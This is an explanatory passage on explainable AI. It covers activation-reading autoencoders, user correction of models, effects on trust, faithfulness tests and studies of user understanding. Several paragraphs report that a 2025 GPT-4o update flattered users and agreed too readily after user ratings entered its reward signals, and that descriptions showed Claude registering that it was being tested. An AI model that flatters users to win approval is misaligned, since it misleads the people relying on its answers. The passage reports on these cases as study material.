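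An oracle may answer correctly without having found the information in the form the question implies. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), it might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader could. The question can also suggest an answer. If the loan officer asked an oracle whether the chatbot had been thinking about the applicant's debt, "yes" would be a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their oracles' test scores by 10 percent in either direction.

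Their natural language autoencoders avoid leading questions because nobody asks one. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short description. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, ĥ. Training reduces the error:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the original were (2, 1) and the reconstruction (1.8, 1.4), the error would be 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The autoencoders in the study recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations. The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries because some early versions without this step had produced garbled text.

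The descriptions have helped researchers find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

People can also steer a model by editing a description of its activations. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Rewriting a sentence would still be much easier for a non-expert than choosing directions from a dictionary.

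The descriptions contain many false details, such as quotations that never appeared in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) substantially reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones in a short final stage of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training also made descriptions less informative about some subjects, even as reconstruction kept improving.

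Claims about what a model "believes" are harder to check than quotations. Descriptions of Claude's activations often mentioned that it was being tested, but less often when the researchers made the test look more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the same pattern would appear if the activations encoded only how artificial the prompt looked, in which case the descriptions would reliably track an internal state but mislabel it.

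An accurate description of a model's activations may still not explain its answer. Karvonen and colleagues, who showed how edits to real user prompts can reveal the cause of odd behaviour, also tested three tools that read activations. None of them improved predictions of whether an edit would change the response, compared with reading the conversation alone. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. If the description of a loan chatbot's activations mentions high debt, the loan officer still has to change the debt ratio and ask again to find out whether debt affected the answer.

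## Letting users correct the model

Users who learn why a model made a mistake will often want to fix it. Steering changes a language model's behaviour only while software keeps altering its activations. A lasting correction has to change the model's weights, its training data or the stored information it reads.

### The correction loop

Most systems that accept corrections to their explanations work in a loop:

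1. The model makes a prediction about a case.
2. The system explains the prediction, for example by highlighting the words that counted most.
3. The user marks what is wrong with the prediction, the explanation or both.
4. Software turns the marks into new weights or extra training data.
5. The system updates the model and shows the user what has changed.

In ordinary labelling, people supply only the right answer. If a loan officer labels a rejected applicant as one the model should have approved, the label doesn't show whether the model went wrong on income, debt or credit history. Labels are even less useful when a model is right for the wrong reason. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them got most of its pictures right, so confirming those answers would have reinforced the mistake, while marking the snow as irrelevant would have addressed it directly.

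*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) sorts such systems by purpose: training a new model from scratch, letting experts edit a model that already works, and helping people find and fix faults. The same technique can serve more than one purpose.

### Explanatory debugging

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the prediction and the size of each folder, because the classifier is more likely to put a message in the fuller one. Another panel has a pair of bars for every word the classifier uses. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word count more or less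 towards a topic.

The classifier estimates how likely a word is to appear in a topic's messages:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (sum of p over all words + sum of F over all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in the topic's training messages. The term p adds imaginary appearances, normally one per word, so that no word has a probability of zero. Dragging a word's bar upwards increases its p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which together appear 100 times in the hockey messages, and "Canadian" accounts for two of those appearances. The probability of "Canadian" is (1 + 2) / (10 + 100) = 0.027. If the user raises its p to 9, the probability becomes (9 + 2) / (18 + 100) = 0.093, more than three times as high.

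If p stayed fixed, this edit would lose influence as the user filed more messages. With ten times as many appearances of every word, a p of 9 would raise the probability only from 0.021 to 0.028. EluciDebug recalculates p as the training set grows so that the edit keeps its influence. This follows Kulesza and colleagues' design principle that a system should always honour feedback, since people stop giving it if nothing seems to happen. They also wanted changes to be visible and easy to reverse, so EluciDebug offers unlimited undo, uses arrows to show whether its confidence in each prediction has risen or fallen, and shades any message whose predicted topic has just changed.

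In their study, 77 people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes improving a classifier that had started with only five messages in each folder. One group could only label messages, while the other could also see the explanations and edit the words. The table gives the average results. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and is lower when a classifier misses a topic's messages or includes the wrong ones.

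| | Labels only | Labels, explanations and word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the short word list used in the study | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Word editing worked better than labelling alone when the classifier used a short list of words, and each action improved the classifier about twice as much. But the label-only group labelled nearly four times as many messages, and these helped more once the classifier could use every word. Explanatory debugging therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce, such as when someone has just created a folder. An interface should still encourage labelling where it is quick, since three people in the editing group labelled no messages.

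The difference in understanding is harder to interpret, because only the editing group had a chart of word weights to consult during the test. Even with the explanations, people scored 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size. The study also introduced explanations and editing together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Marking features as irrelevant

EluciDebug's classifier has an adjustable number for each word, but a neural network may have millions of weights, none of them labelled with a word. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) put the correction into the training data instead, an approach they call explanatory interactive learning. Their program, CAIPI, picks a case the model is unsure about and shows the user the prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If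 the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part.

CAIPI then copies the case several times, gives the marked part different values in each copy, keeps the label the same and retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. Suppose a loan officer agrees that an applicant should be refused but thinks that credit history shouldn't count. The program might add applicants with the values (3, 40, 0), (3, 40, 7) and (3, 40, 15), all labelled "refuse". With enough such copies for enough applicants, credit history no longer helps to predict the label, so training pushes its weight towards zero. Teso and Kersting call the copies counterexamples. Unlike counterfactual explanations, they keep the original output and are meant to teach the model rather than the user.

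The researchers tested the method on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. A network trained without corrections relied on the patches and classified only 48 percent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82 percent.

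That is a large improvement, but it assumes the user marks the patch in every training picture and never makes a mistake. The benefit also depends on the model. In another test on tiny coloured pictures, corrections barely affected one classifier but clearly changed the rule learned by another, which was better suited to relying on a few features.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had earlier changed the training objective instead of the data. In simplified notation, training minimises:

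loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (A × slope)² + λ₂ × Σ weight²

The first sum runs over every case and feature. A is 1 if someone has marked the feature as irrelevant in that case, and 0 otherwise. The slope measures how much a tiny change in the feature would alter the sum of the logarithms of the model's output probabilities. λ₁ sets how strongly training enforces the marks. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the weights small.

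For the refused applicant, the slope for credit history is 0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.23), or about 0.11. Marking credit history as irrelevant in this case therefore adds about 0.012 to the sum, and training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the weight. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the feature because people can mark features incorrectly and a feature may be irrelevant in one case but important in another.

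When Teso and Kersting tried this penalty on the clothing pictures, accuracy reached 85 percent, slightly higher than with one counterexample per picture but lower than with several. The penalty works only with models for which software can calculate slopes, such as neural networks, while counterexamples work with any model that can learn from extra data.

Ross and colleagues also estimated how much marking a person would have to do. They used small pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. It needed marks on about 1,000 pictures, or 5 percent of the dataset, to learn the top-row rule instead. But 50 marked pictures were enough when the researchers included marked pictures in every training step.

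When nobody knows in advance which reasons are good, Ross and colleagues propose training one model, then training another with a penalty for using the features the first relied on most. Repeating this produces several models that make predictions for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them.

Marking a feature as irrelevant is too crude when the feature matters but the model has its effect backwards. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because those patients had received better care, which improved their outcomes. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop predicting lower risk for these patients, but it still wouldn't predict the higher risk they actually face, so the doctor needs a way to reverse the direction of the effect.

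### How a correction can backfire

With a simple model, users can change the effect of a feature directly, but an explanation may lead them to make the wrong edit. The attribution chart for the refused applicant shows that a short credit history lowers the score by 0.6 points compared with the average applicant. A loan officer who finds this too harsh might reduce the weight of credit history from 0.2 to 0.1.

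The applicant's score then falls from −1.2 to −1.4, and the probability of approval drops from 0.23 to 0.20, because the applicant's two years of credit history now add only 0.2 points instead of 0.4. The bar for this feature was negative because the average applicant gained even more from it. The edit shrinks the bar from −0.6 to −0.3, so the chart looks as if the correction has worked.

Halving the weight lowers the score of everyone with any credit history. To keep the average applicant's score at 0.7, the officer also has to raise the constant from −2 to −1.5. The refused applicant's score then rises to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, but the applicant is still refused. The table also shows the results for two other applicants.

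| Applicant | Original model | Weight halved | Weight halved and constant raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant (3, 40, 2) | −1.2, refuse | −1.4, refuse | −0.9, refuse |
| Average applicant (4, 30, 5) | 0.7, approve | 0.2, approve | 0.7, approve |
| Longer credit history (3, 40, 8) | 0.0, approve | −0.8, refuse | −0.3, refuse |
| No credit history (4, 30, 0) | −0.3, refuse | −0.3, refuse | 0.2, approve |

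Even the second version doesn't change the decision that the officer wanted to correct. It helps an applicant with no credit history but disadvantages one with eight years of it. The bank may want this trade-off, but the officer can't see it from a single applicant's chart. An interface should therefore show users how an edit would affect other cases before they save it, including how many decisions would change and for whom.

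*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents an editor with this kind of preview. It lets users redraw the curves of a generalized additive model. In the paper's example, a doctor expects the risk of dying from pneumonia to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87, and smooths that part of the curve to match. One panel shows the model's performance, updated during editing, and another shows the characteristics of the patients the edit affects. A history panel lets the doctor compare versions, undo changes and record the reasons for them.

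Performance figures can't show whether an edit is right. In the asthma case, the old records showed better outcomes for patients with asthma, so a medically sensible correction could make the model look less accurate on those records. The written reasons for the edit would then be important to anyone reviewing it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), another paper about GAM Changer, describes the tool's purpose as aligning models with people's knowledge and values, and values are even harder to check against past data.

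A bank also has to decide who may edit what. The refused applicant should be able to correct a wrong debt ratio in the bank's records, but not change a model weight that applies to every other applicant.

### Effects on trust and frustration

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they were asked to correct it. They showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each picture were right. About half also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and were told that the system would learn from their corrections.

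In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. In some groups the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over three rounds, while in others it stayed at 80 percent or fell. Whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, people who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't correct them. The researchers think this is probably because fixing an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable.

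Their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), weakens this conclusion. It combined two of the original groups with new participants, for a total of 107, to separate the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the system was learning. That belief made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes had a worse impression of how the system had changed over time, but they didn't trust it significantly less. Its abstract still says that feedback lowered trust in this task, which fits the 2020 results better than it fits the new analysis.

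Two further experiments in the follow-up, with 144 and 94 people, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could edit the list of the five most influential words. This had no significant effect on their trust or on how accurate they thought the classifier was. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an obvious error feels like repair work, while choosing relevant words feels like bringing the system closer to one's own thinking. However, the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the text classifier showing reasons for its predictions while the face detector only drew boxes.

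In both text experiments, people in every group thought the classifier had become more accurate, although it hadn't changed. A user's impression that a correction has worked is therefore poor evidence that it has. The system should measure the improvement on cases that the user hasn't corrected.

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people see a model's faults but can't do anything about them. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball. Some saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some could correct the labels, others could suggest more useful words, and the rest could give no feedback.

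With a classifier that was about 76 percent accurate, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. Results were worst when users saw an explanation but had no way to respond. But people who suggested words rated the classifier as less accurate than people who gave no feedback. This partly agrees with the face-detection results and suggests that correcting a model can draw attention to its errors while making them less annoying.

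With a classifier that was about 94 percent accurate, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. Asking people to suggest words without showing them an explanation reduced trust, compared with giving no explanation and asking for no feedback. Designers who want detailed corrections should therefore show people an explanation as well.

Many people also expected the weaker classifier to improve by itself. Among those who had given it no feedback, 53 percent thought it would now correctly label an email it had got wrong. One participant said it would learn from what it did wrong. If a system doesn't learn from use, its interface should make this clear, or users may assume that a mistake they have noticed will not happen again.

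When the researchers later applied participants' feedback to the weaker classifier, its accuracy rose to an average of 83.6 percent with corrected labels and 86.2 percent with suggested words. Explanations made almost no difference to these gains. Explanations may still help people understand the classifier, but in this simple task people already knew which words were associated with hockey.

### Correcting a chatbot

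A chatbot user can correct a mistake by typing a message, but other controls may have longer-lasting effects.

| What the user does | What changes | Who may be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Points out an error in the chat | The text the model reads for the rest of the conversation | This user, in this conversation |
| Edits or deletes a stored memory | The information the model receives in later conversations | This user |
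| Rates an answer with a thumbs up or down | Possibly the training of a later model | Possibly every user |

Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, studied a chatbot from Meta with several such controls. Clicking one of its messages opened a "Why This Message" window about how the chatbot had generated it. A thumbs-down button opened a list of possible reasons for the rating, and a separate page listed what the chatbot had remembered about the user and itself. After chatting for 10 to 20 minutes, the 40 participants rated the usefulness of the window at 3.0 out of 5 on average and that of the memory page at 4.0.

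Participants were most interested in an explanation when a message made no sense or contained an error they had noticed, so a fluent but false answer would be less likely to make them open the explanation window. Some also found that rating messages or reading explanations interrupted the conversation. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and would rather have evaluated the chatbot afterwards. Collecting feedback at the end would be less disruptive, but the user would have to remember which message was wrong.

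A thumbs up contains much less information than an edited word weight. It shows that someone liked an answer, but not whether the answer was correct. If a loan officer has already decided to approve an applicant and a chatbot agrees, the officer may rate the answer highly straight away, although it could take years to find out whether the applicant repays the loan. A model trained to get high ratings can therefore learn to agree with people.

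This contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following month, explains that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It still considered ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But treating approval as a measure of quality is risky without a separate check for flattery.

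Memories are easier to correct because they are ordinary text. If David's travel assistant has stored that he travels with a small child, he can delete this before planning a trip alone. ChatGPT has let users view and delete saved memories since 2024, and Claude has a memory summary that users can read and edit. But a list of memories may not include everything an assistant can use. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to use information from past conversations that it had not saved as memories, so deleting an entry may not be enough if the same fact appears in an old chat.

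A list of memories also doesn't show which of them influenced a particular answer. David could ask the assistant, but it might not mention that it had tailored its answer to him. A better test is to delete the memory he suspects and ask his original question again in several new conversations.

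## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and understood

Researchers test the faithfulness of explanations in bulk by removing whatever each one marks as important and checking whether the output changes. David runs a small version of this test when he deletes a stored memory and repeats his question. Faithfulness tests need no participants, and Bove and colleagues argue that developers should run them before any other evaluation. Otherwise, if users later make mistakes, it is hard to tell whether they misunderstood the explanation or the explanation itself was inaccurate.

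### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces features with neutral values one at a time, in the order of importance given by an explanation, and records how quickly the output changes. An insertion test starts from an entirely neutral input and restores the features in the same order.

Choosing the neutral value is difficult for the same reason as choosing the baseline for an attribution chart. If the test replaces the refused applicant's values with the average applicant's, changing income raises the score most, so an explanation that ranks income first does best. If the test uses the approved neighbour's values or zeros instead, an explanation that ranks the debt ratio first does best.

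An explanation that attributes the decision to income therefore passes or fails depending on a setting in the test. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens with linear models generally. If the test replaces features with zeros, methods that take each feature's value into account, such as Integrated Gradients, score best. If it adds random noise instead, the best scores go to methods that show only how steeply the output responds to each feature. For the loan model, the feature weights alone would then score best, even though the weight for debt is misleadingly small.

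They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on a large image network, and the ranking from the deletion test changed depending on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. Rankings from the insertion test were steadier, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from steps where the images looked very unlike the training data. Methods may score well on this test mostly by quickly turning a strange image into a recognisable one.

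Tests can also disagree because they ask for different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several, including these two:

sufficiency = output for the full input − output with only the named features kept

comprehensiveness = output for the full input − output with the named features removed

The output here is the model's probability for the decision being explained. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. For example, a stricter bank might refuse anyone who has a debt ratio above 50 percent or earns less than 2,000 euros a month. If an applicant has both problems and the explanation names only debt, it gets a perfect sufficiency score, because debt alone is enough for a refusal. But it fails on comprehensiveness, because the low income would still lead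 to a refusal if the debt were removed.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think neither is the true measure of faithfulness, and that the choice depends on what readers will take the explanation to mean. If the stricter bank's applicant will use the letter to decide what to fix, comprehensiveness matters more, because paying off the debt alone would not be enough.

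Their main example is the letter US lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Official guidance requires these reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored, but allows different ways of selecting them. A lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the cut-off. In the loan example, the first comparison lists income first, while the second lists debt first if people just above the cut-off resemble the neighbour, whose score is 0.2. A deletion test of the letter should use the same comparison as the letter, or it will mark down a reason that the guidance allows.

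### Randomisation checks

A randomisation check changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that an explanation of a network should change when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. For the loan model, this would mean replacing 0.8, −0.05 and 0.2 with arbitrary numbers. If the chart kept the same bars, it would not depend on how the model treats income or debt. In another version, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

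They applied both checks to methods that highlight parts of an image. The simplest method, which measures how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same picture however much of the network they randomised. Its highlights looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

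Visual inspection would have missed other problems. After the researchers randomised many layers, the Integrated Gradients explanation still showed the outline of a bird, although its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

Later work weakened the case for using the check to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an excellent score because two random pictures never resemble each other. A faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers change, because those layers cannot respond to anything the lower layers have filtered out, such as the surface of a lake. Guided Backpropagation also clearly beat the simple pixel method in their version of the deletion test, which blurred parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks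 for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified randomisation check that used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label.

A failed check is a reason to investigate a method but not enough to reject it, and a pass proves little. Comparing trained models with random ones is still useful for testing newer tools. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting directions got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the directions reflect anything the model has learned.

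Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting a known reason in the data, as in the hint test for language models. But a model trained on planted data may reach the right answer another way, so they still have to confirm that it uses the planted reason.

### Asking users to predict the model

Once an explanation has passed the test for accuracy, the next test is whether it helps people understand the model. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new case. A question about the loan model might read: "An applicant earns 5,000 euros a month and has a debt ratio of 50 percent and one year of credit history. Will the model approve the application?" The applicant's score is −0.3, so the answer is no. This is a good question because anyone who thinks the bank simply approves people who earn over 4,000 euros will get it wrong.

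In counterfactual simulation, people see a case with the model's output and predict the output after a change. For example, they may be told that the model refused an applicant with an income of 3,000 euros, a debt ratio of 40 percent and two years of credit history, then asked whether it would approve the same person with a debt ratio of 20 percent. The model would refuse again, because the score would be −0.2.

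People can often answer such questions without having learned anything from the explanation, because they already expect banks to prefer high incomes and low debts. Hiding the feature names prevents this. The forward question becomes "Feature A is 5, feature B is 50 and feature C is 1. Is the output type 1 or type 2?" Cheng and colleagues' quiz included a few questions of this kind. Real loan officers do have prior beliefs about lending, though, and will combine them with the explanation, so it makes sense to ask questions both with and without the names.

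*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which a language model takes the place of the human participant. When the language model could see the names of the possible answers, it often agreed with the classifier more than 70 percent of the time without any explanation or examples, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases. Adding explanations helped little. After the researchers hid the names, the best-scoring explanation simply named the class, which revealed what each hidden label stood for but not how the classifier worked.

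The choice of test questions also matters. When Hong and Roth added background facts to their follow-up questions, a strong language model correctly predicted 62.7 percent of the answers from GPT-4 and other models without seeing any explanations. This was its highest score without explanations for any type of question, which left less room for explanations to help.

### Which explanations helped people predict

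Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a study to isolate the effect of explanations. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Participants saw no explanations for the test cases, because an explanation such as a LIME chart can reveal the model's output for the case it explains. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so guessing the correct label instead of the model's output would score only 50 percent. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

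The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which made 39 tests in all. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME weights;
- Anchor, which gives an if-then rule that holds for similar cases;
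- a series of edits that leads to the opposite prediction;
- a prototype, meaning a similar example from the training data;
- a combination of all four.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, averaged over the two types of test. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, averaged over the two datasets. No other improvement was statistically significant, and the combination did no better than its parts. The researchers made 20 such comparisons, so about one would have been significant by chance even if none of the explanations worked. The margins of error were also around 10 points either way, so some of the apparently useless explanations may have helped, and the ranking of methods has proved less reliable than the test design.

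In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 online participants learned how an AI classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The attributes had names, but the two outcomes were labelled only "Type 1" and "Type 2". Some participants saw a decision tree of if-then rules, others saw weights, and a third group alternated between the two. Each participant predicted the AI's answer 40 times, sometimes with the explanation visible and sometimes with it hidden, and then tried 40 times to reverse the AI's answer by changing one attribute.

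When people could see the explanation, rules worked better than weights for mushrooms, with 78.7 percent of forward predictions correct against 65.6 percent. When they relied on memory, weights worked better for wine, with 72.3 percent correct against 63.9 percent. Hiding the rules lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. In an earlier think-aloud study of 24 students, participants remembered roughly which attributes counted for or against an outcome but mixed up the exact thresholds in the tree, which may explain why accuracy fell when the rules were hidden.

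Reversing the answer was harder. For wine, participants succeeded in 43.6 percent of attempts with weights and 26.8 percent with rules. For mushrooms, success rates with weights and rules did not differ significantly. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check before the study began, so these results cover only people who could already read the displays.

To find out how people reached their answers, the researchers built a cognitive model called CoXAM. It simulates a person with an imperfect memory who can choose among seven strategies observed in the think-aloud study, such as adding up rough contributions or following the tree. It favours the strategy with the highest value:

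value = chance of success − cost per second × seconds needed

CoXAM's forward accuracy came within about 2 percentage points of people's on average, across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility. The researchers had fitted it to the same participants' answers, which makes the close match less impressive. CoXAM can't yet replace a user study, but it can suggest why users struggle. In its simulations, users given rules tried to reverse the AI's answer by repeating an earlier change in about 43 percent of attempts. This was quick but had the lowest success rate. If real users do the same, a designer could show them why the earlier change no longer works.

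### Faithfulness, understanding and self-reports

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far an explanation's faithfulness affects people's understanding. They told 200 participants that an AI was sorting curves into two classes. A peak or dip at one point determined the class, but random bumps of similar size disguised it. A heatmap showed participants where to look, and how much it overlapped with the peak or dip varied between groups. Participants could not use prior knowledge, and guessing would have been right half the time.

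| Overlap of heatmap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70 percent overlap, people did little better than chance, and a further drop to 55 percent made no meaningful difference. Even with a perfectly accurate heatmap, many people still predicted at around chance level. An explanation that passes a faithfulness test therefore still needs to be tested with users.

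Asking people whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor substitute. In Baer and colleagues' exploratory analysis, participants' ratings of the explanations tracked participants' own accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct. The ratings were therefore uninformative in the groups that saw flawed heatmaps, where a developer could have used them to spot a bad explanation. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the model's outputs, and their participants gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings.

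Even a well-designed prediction test does not measure the quality of people's decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given level. The AI was right 75 percent of the time and explained its answers with either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, which served as a proxy, or stand-in, for the real task. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations.

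| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Photos (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Photos (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong | Not applicable | Photos 63%, ingredients 48% |

A team that ran only the proxy task would have concluded that people preferred the photos and that the two explanations worked equally well. Relying on people's preferences after the real task would have led the team to choose the ingredients, which left participants worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The researchers suspect that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skim it. When 11 people thought aloud while judging meals, most preferred the photos, as in the proxy task, perhaps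 because talking made them pay attention.

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but they used only one task and two explanations. Prediction tests are still a reasonable way to find out whether people understand a model, but a product meant to improve decisions also needs a test of reliance, which measures when people follow the AI and when they overrule it.

### How many participants a study needs

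Many studies of explanations are too small to detect the effects they look for. The number of people needed depends on d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and an explanation adds 1 point, d is 0.5. For two separate groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

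people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. Halving d quadruples the number of people needed. A study needs roughly 63 people per group for d = 0.5 and 175 for d = 0.3.

The formula also works in reverse, to show what a finished study could have detected.

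| Study | People per group | Smallest d detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Kruschel and colleagues: chatbot or fixed answers | about 21 | 0.86 |
| Karny and colleagues: with or without the sunburst | about 40 | 0.63 |
| Zhou and colleagues: interactive or static explanation | about 44 | 0.60 |
| Baer and colleagues: two levels of overlap | about 50 | 0.56 |

Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between their groups, but a study of that size would miss a true difference of 0.5 about two times in three. Their result justifies a larger study but isn't evidence that chatbots don't help.

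Choosing the sample size in advance helps, but it requires a good estimate of how much people's scores will vary. Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. In the group with perfect heatmaps it was 24, because some people worked out the rule and others never did. The 6.5-point difference between the groups with 100 and 85 percent overlap (d = 0.31) was therefore inconclusive. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 160 people per group, or about 130 with the one-sided test they used.

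Small studies also overestimate the effects they find. With 20 people per group, an observed difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true size.

Asking each person more questions makes individual scores more precise, but it doesn't replace recruiting more people. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations answered 74 percent of questions correctly, compared with 68 percent for those who saw only the AI's advice. The advice-only group had only 19 people. The significance test treated all 2,016 answers from the two groups as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. The test therefore overstates the evidence for this benefit.

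A study needs fewer participants if everyone uses both versions. If people's scores on the two versions correlate at 0.5, about 32 people are enough to detect a d of 0.5, instead of 126 in two separate groups. This works well for comparing how quickly people find an answer. It works less well for understanding, because someone who has learned from one explanation how the loan model treats debt will still know it when they see the other. Testing understanding this way therefore requires a different model for each version, with half of the participants starting with each version.

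## Testing whether users make better decisions

To test whether an explanation helps a loan officer tell good advice from bad, researchers need cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or didn't repay. They also need a record of what the officer would have decided without the AI.

### Deciding twice

In the usual test, people decide each case twice. For example, a loan officer reads an application and makes a decision alone, then sees the model's advice, with or without an explanation, and decides again. If the officer first chose to approve the applicant and the model advises refusal, the officer should switch only if the applicant would have defaulted.

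Two rates describe how people handle such disagreements. Max Schemmer and colleagues defined them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

switching rate = cases where the user switched to the right answer / cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

holding-firm rate = cases where the user kept the right answer / cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

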